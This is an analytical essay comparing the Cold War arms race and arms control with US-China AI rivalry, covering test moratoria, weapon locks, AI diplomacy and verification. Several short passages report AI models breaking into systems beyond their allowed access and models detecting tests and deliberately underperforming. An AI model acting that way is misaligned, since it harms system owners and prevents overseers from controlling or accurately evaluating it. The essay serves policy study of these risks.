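Goldstein and Freeman measured diplomacy, though, not weapons. A government can respond to an insult within a day, but matching a rival's missile programme takes years. Their results are therefore a better guide to export bans and truces, which Washington and Beijing can also change overnight, than to the training of frontier models.

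### What carries over to AI

The 1909 scare may be the most useful precedent, because the Admiralty had correct facts about orders and factories but drew the wrong conclusion about finished ships. An American analyst who learns how many chips a Chinese company has bought faces the same difficulty. The company also needs enough electricity, good software and skilled engineers to build a strong model, and a shortage of any of these could cause delays, as late armour plate did for the ships.

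Estimates of a rival's strength also tend to swing between too low and too high. The British underestimated Germany until 1908 and overestimated it in 1909. American analysts expected the first Soviet missile test later than it came, then predicted too many missiles, and then too few for most of a decade. The worst time to set long-term policy is probably just after a surprise, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Kimi K3, because analysts are likely to overcorrect for their last mistake.

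Cost slowed past arms races, but it may not slow the one in AI. A battleship earned nothing, so the German treasury had to choose between the fleet and the army. AI companies have paying customers and investors, so the build-up can continue without a government budget or a foreign threat. Domestic causes therefore matter even more than they did in the naval race, and the build-up might slow very little if the rival country became friendlier.

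AI also has uses in almost every field, and the same model can serve civilian and military users. This makes military AI hard to restrict without restricting civilian AI too. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have this problem in 1972, when they could give up most missile defences without disrupting civilian services or industry.

AI capabilities are also harder to count than warships or missiles. Sondhaus compares dreadnoughts with nuclear warheads because governments counted both as measures of national strength. Dawson could see a keel from the ice, and satellites ended fears of a missile gap because early Soviet missiles needed huge launch sites. Chips and data centers are the closest equivalent in AI, but a photograph of a data center shows roughly how much power it uses, not what its models can do or whether the same models are also running elsewhere.

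The biggest difference is how quickly a rival's advance can be copied. Germany learned from HMS Dreadnought that such a ship was possible, but still had to design and build its own, and the Soviet Union needed about five years to follow the Americans to multiple warheads. Chinese developers can match an American model within months, partly by studying it or training on its answers. When an American company releases a better model, Chinese models therefore improve too, whether or not anyone in Beijing feels threatened. In Richardson's equations, this would appear as a strong reaction to the rival, even if the Chinese developer were a start-up that only wanted customers.

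## Past cases of mutual restraint and shared safety technology

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union copied each other's restraint less often than they copied each other's weapons. Still, several times one country stopped a dangerous activity and the other did the same within months or even days. In one case, American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to learn about a safety device.

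### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the open air between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), and people around the world worried about the fallout. The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing, just after it had finished a big series and when the Americans were about to begin one. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1958) called it "peculiar" that Moscow promised a halt in bold headlines and added in small type that it might test again if the Americans did. Chinese commentators made a similar objection in 2026, when American AI executives proposed a slowdown while their companies were ahead.

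The Soviet gesture still put Washington under pressure. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests. The day after they agreed, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once negotiations began on October 31, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all hurried through some last tests in September and October.

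The Soviet Union then tested again after the starting date. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would still not test "for the time being." Soviet testing stopped within days. A strict tit-for-tat player would have resumed testing, but Eisenhower let one defection pass, and both sides refrained from testing for almost three years.

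In the nuclear test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to check each other. Tests in the open air were easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. In January 1959 American scientists announced that the two were harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had thought. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected Moscow to see this as a breach of faith. The Soviet delegation was right to dispute the new figures, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

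By the early 1960s the argument was about how many suspicious events foreign inspectors could visit each year. The usual American figure was 20, meant to cover a fifth of the unexplained events on Soviet territory. Moscow usually offered three. Suppose there were 100 such events a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test. Their chances of catching at least one would have been:

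| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 6 | 27% |
| 3 | 14% |

President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five inspections. Three inspections would have detected a violation about half as often as six, and neither number would have been much use without intelligence to guide the inspectors. But inspections also threatened Soviet secrecy. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

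The moratorium was already weak by then. In December 1959 Eisenhower let the American pledge expire. He said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States would consider itself free to test but would announce it before resuming tests. On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Wellerstein (2021) recounts in *An unearthly spectacle* that when the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. The Soviet Union announced the decision on August 30 and began testing on September 1. In October it exploded the largest bomb ever built, at half its designed strength.

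No American test had provoked the Soviet resumption. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961) reports that the Soviet military wanted to test new designs and that Western firmness over Berlin had made a show of strength attractive. It adds that Moscow had probably expected the Americans to resume first, that spring, and take the blame. Crews had been preparing the Soviet test sites for many months, which the moratorium did not prevent. Kennedy responded with underground tests within weeks but put off atmospheric ones until the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

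In the race models, a pause becomes harder to keep as each side's ability to break out of it grows. The moratorium had this weakness from the start, because a country that prepared in secret gained a lead of several months over one that kept to the spirit of the pause.

### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. This promise was the kind of small, reversible first step that Osgood had recommended. It required the United States to give up little, because both countries had finished their latest atmospheric test series by the end of 1962.

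Moscow responded quickly. It stopped jamming American radio so that Soviet citizens could hear the speech, and two main Soviet newspapers printed the full text, according to Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023). On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats.

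The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It needed no foreign inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree how to verify a ban on them. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued, which it did for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

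Both governments took further steps without a treaty. They announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and withdrew some troops from the front line in Central Europe. Officials consulted informally before each announcement but did not verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw these months as a test of Osgood's theory and called them "the Kennedy experiment". In his account, friendly gestures reduced fear on each side, which made negotiation possible. The process stalled in the autumn partly because officials worried that its success was letting Western hopes get out of control. West Germany also objected, and an election year was near. The Belfer Center points out that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson, so the process may have lasted longer than Etzioni thought.

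His reading has three weaknesses. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had been corresponding secretly before the speech, and Kennedy's staff had sounded out the Soviets, so it didn't come without warning. Washington had also already proposed versions of the treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Finally, both leaders had other reasons to sign. The missile crisis had frightened them, and Kennedy wanted to stop China from getting the bomb. His negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China by making it the only country that refused to cooperate.

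The speech therefore probably sped up an agreement that both leaders already had reasons to want. That was still a considerable achievement, because Khrushchev had refused to consider a limited ban until late that spring. A country that is ready to cooperate may need a public sign that it won't look foolish for doing so.

The treaty survived small breaches as well. Underground tests sometimes blew radioactive dust into the air, and an American test in 1970 raised a cloud 8,000 feet high. The State Department thought some Soviet tests had technically violated the treaty, but the two governments had an informal understanding not to criticize each other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). China never signed the treaty. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980.

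### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stock, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought such weapons were slow to take effect, depended on the weather and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They were also cheap, so the main effect of an American programme might be to help poorer countries learn how to make them. Giving them up therefore made sense even if no other country did the same.

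The Soviet Union seemed to follow in 1971, when it stopped insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons and agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. Countries began to sign the resulting convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

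Soviet leaders then expanded their biological weapons programme. From about 1973 they hid much of it inside a civilian organization called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

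Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were carrying on in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme, so that it would waste money. The effect on Soviet decisions is uncertain. But Nixon had no easy way to prove that he had kept his word, because any large laboratory or vaccine factory could have concealed weapons work.

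Promises about AI raise the same difficulty. Outsiders might notice if a company stopped releasing models, but they would find it much harder to confirm that it had stopped training them.

### The 1991 initiatives

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup attempt left the Soviet Union falling apart, with nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same.

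Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By mid-1992 the tactical weapons based in the other republics were back in Russia. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

Bush gave up little. Many of the weapons were meant to stop an invasion of West Germany, which was no longer likely once the Soviet Union had lost its allies. Gorbachev wanted to collect his weapons because he might soon lose control of the places where they were kept. The usual negotiations would have taken years, and the Soviet government might have collapsed before they finished.

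Neither side checked whether the other had kept its promises. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from about 12,000 weapons to almost 22,000, a gap larger than the whole American tactical stockpile. Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters, but nobody outside could confirm this. American officials have complained that Russia did not fully keep its promises on ground-based weapons. Because the initiatives were informal, they were quick, but there was no agreed way to settle that complaint.

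### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American nuclear bombs attached to allied aircraft, with a lone American soldier and his rifle as the main protection against theft or misuse. Two years later Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe. The device is called a permissive action link, and in outline it works like this:

1. The lock interrupts the circuit that arms the weapon, so the bomb can't produce a nuclear explosion even if somebody drops it or presses the right buttons.
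2. The crew doesn't have the code. It arrives from higher command together with an order to use the weapon.
3. The crew enters the code, and the lock closes the circuit.
4. In later versions, a few wrong codes in a row disable the weapon until specialists repair it.

The fourth feature, a limit on tries, matters because the first electrical locks used only four digits. A thief who tried one code every 30 seconds could try all 10,000 in three and a half days. A limit of ten tries cuts the chance of success to one in a thousand. Designers also put the lock deep inside the weapon, so that a thief would have to take the bomb apart and rebuild it to bypass the lock.

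A country gains if its rival has such locks too, because a missile launched by a disobedient Soviet colonel would damage an American city as badly as one launched on the Kremlin's orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. The Soviet Union later fitted its own devices. The speech's influence on that decision is unknown, and a government that watched its officers so closely would probably have wanted locks anyway.

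Washington wasn't always so forthcoming. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines its decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024):

| Country | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | American officials shared the general idea of the locks |
| Russia, 1990s | The US paid for safer storage and transport of warheads, and the two countries' specialists worked together |
| China, 1990s | Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in the locks, and the Clinton administration declined to help |
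| Pakistan, after 2001 | The US gave equipment and training for guarding nuclear sites, but not its locks |

Ding attributes much of this pattern to the complexity of the technology. Hostility alone doesn't explain it, because the Soviet Union of 1962 was far more dangerous to the United States than Pakistan was in 2001. An official can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but a modern lock is part of the warhead's design. To help install one, the United States has to learn how the rival's weapon works, and the rival learns something about American weapons in return. That takes long, close contact between specialists, which American and Russian scientists built up in the 1990s. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories had also begun, but they ended in accusations of Chinese spying. Pakistan feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington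 disable its weapons.

One argument against sharing is that a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep them at higher readiness. This is the same risk compensation that appears in the race models. Ding's explanation rests on a handful of decisions, several of which are still partly secret. In the Chinese and Pakistani cases, law and domestic politics also favored the same outcome as complexity did.

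If Ding is right, AI safety ideas that can be explained in a published paper should pass easily between the United States and China, and many already have. Safeguards that engineers must adapt to a particular model, with access to its weights, are more like the modern locks. Trust has become scarce even in nuclear security. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since ended official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organization. NTI and its Chinese partners still hold an unofficial dialogue at the centre.

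### Hotlines and rules for ships

Some measures make accidents less likely to turn into wars without limiting any weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. It used teleprinters because leaders who speak different languages under stress can easily misunderstand each other on the telephone. Both sides used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

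For years before 1972, the American and Soviet navies harassed each other at sea. Ships cut across each other's paths, aircraft buzzed decks, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships in two days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, the day before the missile treaties were signed. It requires captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The navies also meet every year to review complaints in private. Serious incidents became much rarer, and the meetings continued even when relations were at their worst in the early 1980s.

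These measures lasted partly because neither side had to become weaker or trust the other's intentions. But a crisis channel works only if both sides use it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. Beijing has long suspected that crisis channels encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast. It could raise the same objection to the AI incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026.

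### What made restraint last

Some of these steps may have succeeded because they served the interests of the side taking them, were visible, risked little if the rival didn't respond, and came at a good time politically.

| Case | Who wanted it for its own sake? | Could the rival see it? | Cost if unanswered | Political timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Both at first, but not Moscow by 1961 | Above ground yes, below ground doubtful | Low, then rising | Good in 1958, bad in 1961 | Lasted 34 months |
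| 1963 test ban | Both | Yes | Low | Good | Still in force |
| Biological weapons | The United States | Hardly | Low | Fair | Moscow signed and cheated |
| 1991 initiatives | Both | Withdrawals partly, destruction hardly | Low | Very good | Mostly carried out |
| Nuclear locks | Both | No | None | Made little difference | Moscow fitted its own |

Leaders gave up little when they took each of these first steps, so the size of the sacrifice can't explain why the outcomes differed. Leaders seldom take first steps that require them to give up much. Whether each side could see what the other was doing explains more, since the clearest failure was the hidden biological programme. But it doesn't explain every case, because the Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly and fitted locks that Americans couldn't see.

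Whether a rival reciprocates seems to depend on timing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests twice. The first halt began in August 1985 and lasted a year and a half, but the Reagan administration wanted to develop new weapons and kept testing throughout. He announced the second in October 1991. Within a year the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Congress, where many members saw little need for new warheads, had passed a law suspending American tests. The United States has not held a nuclear test explosion since September 1992.

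Timing mattered there because it changed what the Americans wanted. The best predictor of mutual restraint in these cases is therefore the self-interest of the rival, rather than that of the country that moves first. Nixon had excellent reasons to give up biological weapons, but they did not persuade Soviet generals who thought such weapons useful. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 2011) finds the same problem on the American side. In May 1955 the two countries were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but declassified documents suggest that Washington did not want one. Because Washington did not prefer mutual restraint, it was not in a prisoner's dilemma and would not have matched any Soviet concession.

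Five cases can't prove this, especially since they are among the best-known successes and failures. The explanation also becomes circular if we infer what a government wanted from what it did. Gorbachev's two halts are better evidence because the Reagan administration said openly in 1985 that it wanted to keep testing.

The prospect of restraint can also lead a rival to speed up temporarily. China accelerated its nuclear testing schedule when a complete test ban became a prospect in the early 1990s, according to the National Security Archive (2006). China held its last test in July 1996 and signed the ban that September. AI companies that knew when a pause would start would have the same reason to speed up their work beforehand.

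By this standard, safeguards that keep an AI system under its developer's control have better prospects than a slowdown. Chinese and American leaders would each want these safeguards even if the other side had none, just as the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted locks on their own nuclear weapons. A slowdown is more like the nuclear test moratorium, which suited both superpowers in 1958 but only one of them by 1961. A slowdown would need checks that still work after one side changes its mind.

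## Talks, conditional commitments and verification

A government can match a rival's safety step only if it notices the step, believes it is real and knows what response the rival wants. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has promised to slow down or hold back a model. People who want the governments to go further disagree about whether one country's restraint should depend on the other's.

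### What the governments have agreed

American officials have sometimes described more agreement than the documents contain:

| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts of the first government talks on AI | Nothing further |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI, at first only in China's account | Nothing further |
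| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, with another exchange in November; a channel for AI incidents; faster work on military crisis communication | Trump: leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A plan to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship; Xi's call for human control of AI | Bessent: humans take part in military decisions |

In Geneva, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The talks did not continue after the US presidency changed in 2025. Asia Society mainly blames how the talks were staffed, because the diplomats and White House advisers who ran them could neither test frontier models nor tell anyone what to do with those models.

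The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima clearly says that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover AI that warns of an attack or selects targets. A president could therefore keep full control of the decision and still use nuclear weapons because of a false alarm from an AI system.

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, which took four months to arrange. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes it as the first on AI under the Trump administration. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold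 first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue and as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

Trump seemed to be at odds with his negotiator. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a list of results that included the dialogue and the incident channel.

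*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also includes both. The two lists match in substance but use different terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This difference does no harm, but a similar one could arise in a more important promise.

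Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese list from September mentions neither. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents this as his view, not as a joint commitment. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

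Bessent gave a stronger account on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview he limited this to "major military actions", a much weaker rule. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself would break the first version but probably not the second. Xinhua mentions no such agreement.

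Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but an agreement known only from one participant's recollection gives Chinese commanders nothing to follow. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector could watch an operator approve a drone's target and a software update could remove that step the next day.

### A channel without a threshold

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks, but the governments have not said who will staff it, which incidents they will report or what the other side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue share this concern and warn that if an AI system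 interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). They want both countries to put nuclear systems off limits to AI and to keep humans in control of serious cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

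The side receiving an alert in such a crisis would have strong reason to suspect a trick, so it would need grounds for trusting the message. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a possible model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement. The centers are staffed around the clock, and most of their messages have been routine, such as advance notice of missile launches. Each side can compare these messages with what it observes itself, which gives it a record to use in judging an urgent one. An AI channel used only in emergencies would not have built up that record before the first one.

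The incidents of 2026 suggest how hard it will be to set a threshold for notifying the other country. In June, an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. That summer, an OpenAI agent also broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked the company from using them in its defense, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Neither incident was an attack on China, but a Chinese official who had received prompt notice of both would find it easier to believe an American official who later called to say that a model had escaped into a Chinese network and that nobody had sent it there.

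### Safety in parallel

In "AI safety in parallel", Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that each country reduce the risks of its own systems for the sake of its own security, without making that work depend on the other's. The two would exchange warnings and testing methods, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. He would keep chips out of the talks. If Chinese officials offered more safety only in return for looser export controls, he would walk away, since a country that regards safety as a concession will do it badly.

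Talks would still be useful, because officials who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume there are none. Sheehan thinks people in a long technical conversation can soon tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. For example, an American could ask how Chinese testers would notice a model hiding its abilities, and the level of detail in the answer could help show how seriously they had considered the problem. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from trust in its intentions.

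This approach fits measures a country would want anyway, such as Cold War locks on nuclear weapons. It fits the pace of development less well, because better understanding doesn't remove the incentive to race in a prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan himself says his approach may prove insufficient.

It may also be hard to keep the AI talks separate from trade bargaining. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Asia Society suggests starting with biological and nuclear misuse, because neither government wants a third party to have such weapons. Hacking is a more awkward topic, since each side also uses it against the other.

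### Restraint with conditions

Others want to slow the technology itself. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. Nobody has such tools yet.

Amodei's September essay, which Beijing rejected, went further and announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). At the Security Council, he proposed that countries first make small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the last step, probably because it requires them to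 give up the least.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines an American law. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

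An American law can bind American labs, but it becomes tit-for-tat only once Chinese officials know which Chinese actions would prolong American restraint and which would end it. Chip controls protect the lead that lets American labs wait, but they also helped persuade Beijing to reject the idea in September. A negotiator might therefore have to choose between a larger American lead and a China more willing to cooperate.

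Some restraint may not depend on a commitment from the other country. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If American labs slow down for their own reasons, Washington can open talks with China by describing what the labs already do, which is easier than opening with a demand.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

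*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, describes a harsher kind of reciprocity, in which states would sabotage a rival's dash for AI dominance. They might start by having hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centers and their power supply, and finally bomb the buildings. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation and build data centers far from cities.

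The proposal has the advantage of not depending on goodwill. Unlike parallel safety efforts, it also gives the lagging country some influence over the leading one.

A threat works best against something visible, but a dash for dominance may look like ordinary work. If analysts had a 1 percent chance each month of mistaking routine research for the final dash, they would have a 45 percent chance of making at least one such mistake in five years. Sabotage might also achieve little, because a lab that loses a training run can restart from a saved copy, and other sites may hold the same model. Bombing an American or Chinese data center would accomplish more, but it could start the war that the arrangement is supposed to prevent, so the other side may not believe the threat.

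Sabotage also interferes with the other two strategies. A developer that expects attacks will hide and harden its computers, which makes verification harder. And if both countries practice covert sabotage, neither will readily believe an alert that a damaging intrusion was accidental. A frightened government might plausibly resort to sabotage, and that is worth worrying about, but it is not an attractive plan.

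### What each side could check

The largest computing sites are the easiest to find. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, and satellite images can show its cooling equipment and power lines. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would be much harder to find. Even at a large site, outsiders can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

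New AI chips can be counted more reliably than old ones because only a few factories can make them. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is uncertain by the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 each.

Chips could also be used to verify their own location. A trusted server sends a signal that only a particular chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. This can detect that a chip has been moved from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia. It doesn't reveal what the chip computes, and Beijing, already suspicious of the H20, would object to anything that looks like an American tracking device.

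To check a training run, an inspector needs a record of the computation. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and in outline it has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the model.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including its data and settings.
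3. The inspector picks some segments of the run, repeats them and checks that they lead from one fingerprint to the next.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If a developer has falsified 300 segments of a long run and the inspector repeats a random 1 percent of all segments, the inspector has a 95 percent chance of checking at least one false segment. But the developer has to let the inspector use its data and code, which are its most valuable secrets, and the method misses any run on unregistered chips.

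A limit on the size of training runs also becomes less effective over time. California's law on frontier developers applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At a typical efficiency, 100,000 H100s need about a month to perform that many, and 10,000 need nearly ten months. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after two years 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about a month. That run would be well below the legal threshold and could take place in a building that few satellite analysts would examine closely. Much of today's training also consists of models practicing tasks, which closely resembles serving customers.

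Testing the finished model avoids some of this, because testers can measure what it does without knowing how its developer made it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes common tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral body would set the standards, and authorized auditors would issue certificates. Sites that distribute open models, such as Hugging Face, could refuse foreign models without a certificate. Market access would give Chinese developers a reason to comply even without an agreement between Beijing and Washington.

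The main weakness of release tests is that they miss models that labs keep for internal research, where those models might do the most to speed up the race. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and perform below their actual ability. China has less access to American models than the United States has to Chinese ones, because the strongest American models are closed. MacCarthy expects China to start closing its most capable models too, which would leave both sides with equally little access to each other's best models.

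Incident reports take little effort and give away few secrets, but they depend on countries being honest. A country that reports 12 incidents may look more careless than one that reports none, even though the second may have withheld its incidents. The reports are more useful when outside victims can confirm them, as Hugging Face could.

No single verification method would catch a determined cheat, but together they make cheating harder, because a secret project would need unregistered chips, an inconspicuous site and staff who never reveal it. The methods are much better at detecting a giant hidden cluster than at detecting what a known lab does with a model it already has.

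### A 60-day wait, worked through

Amodei's waiting period is a good test because it concerns that kind of hidden activity. In a hypothetical version, a lab that finishes a much stronger model waits 60 days before using it to build a successor. During the wait, the lab may test the new model and continue its research with older ones.

The term "much stronger" needs a numerical definition. On a scale like CAISI's, a gain of 100 points means that the new model solves 64 percent of the tasks that the old one has a 50 percent chance of solving. Both countries could set the threshold at 100 points, measured from the last model that went through a wait. Otherwise a lab could make two gains of 90 points each without ever waiting.

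The United States has the stronger models and is better placed to move first. How far this would set it back depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a lab waits 60 days before using a new model in its research. If the old model makes research 1.2 times as fast as unaided work and the new one 1.5 times, the lab does 72 days' worth of unaided research during the wait instead of 90. Making up the difference takes 12 days at the higher speed, so the wait sets the lab back 12 days. If the new model made research three times as fast as unaided work, the setback would be 36 days. Against an American lead of four to nine months, 12 days is between 4 and 10 percent, and 36 days is between 13 and 30 percent.

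The first wait therefore sets the United States back least if it comes early, before AI does most of the research. Washington should announce two waits from the start, because a single gesture isn't enough to break a pattern of mutual defection. It should also say that it wants China's leading labs to observe the next wait in return. If China doesn't respond, the United States will have lost 24 days and can stop.

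China would have some reason to accept the rule because, unlike a common speed limit, it would help China catch up. A Chinese lab whose new model raises its research speed only from 1 to 1.2 would lose 10 days each time it waited. If both countries waited, China would gain between 2 and 26 days on the United States each time. American opponents could fairly object that the rule favors the follower, and supporters would have to answer that the leader's models are also the most likely to cause trouble.

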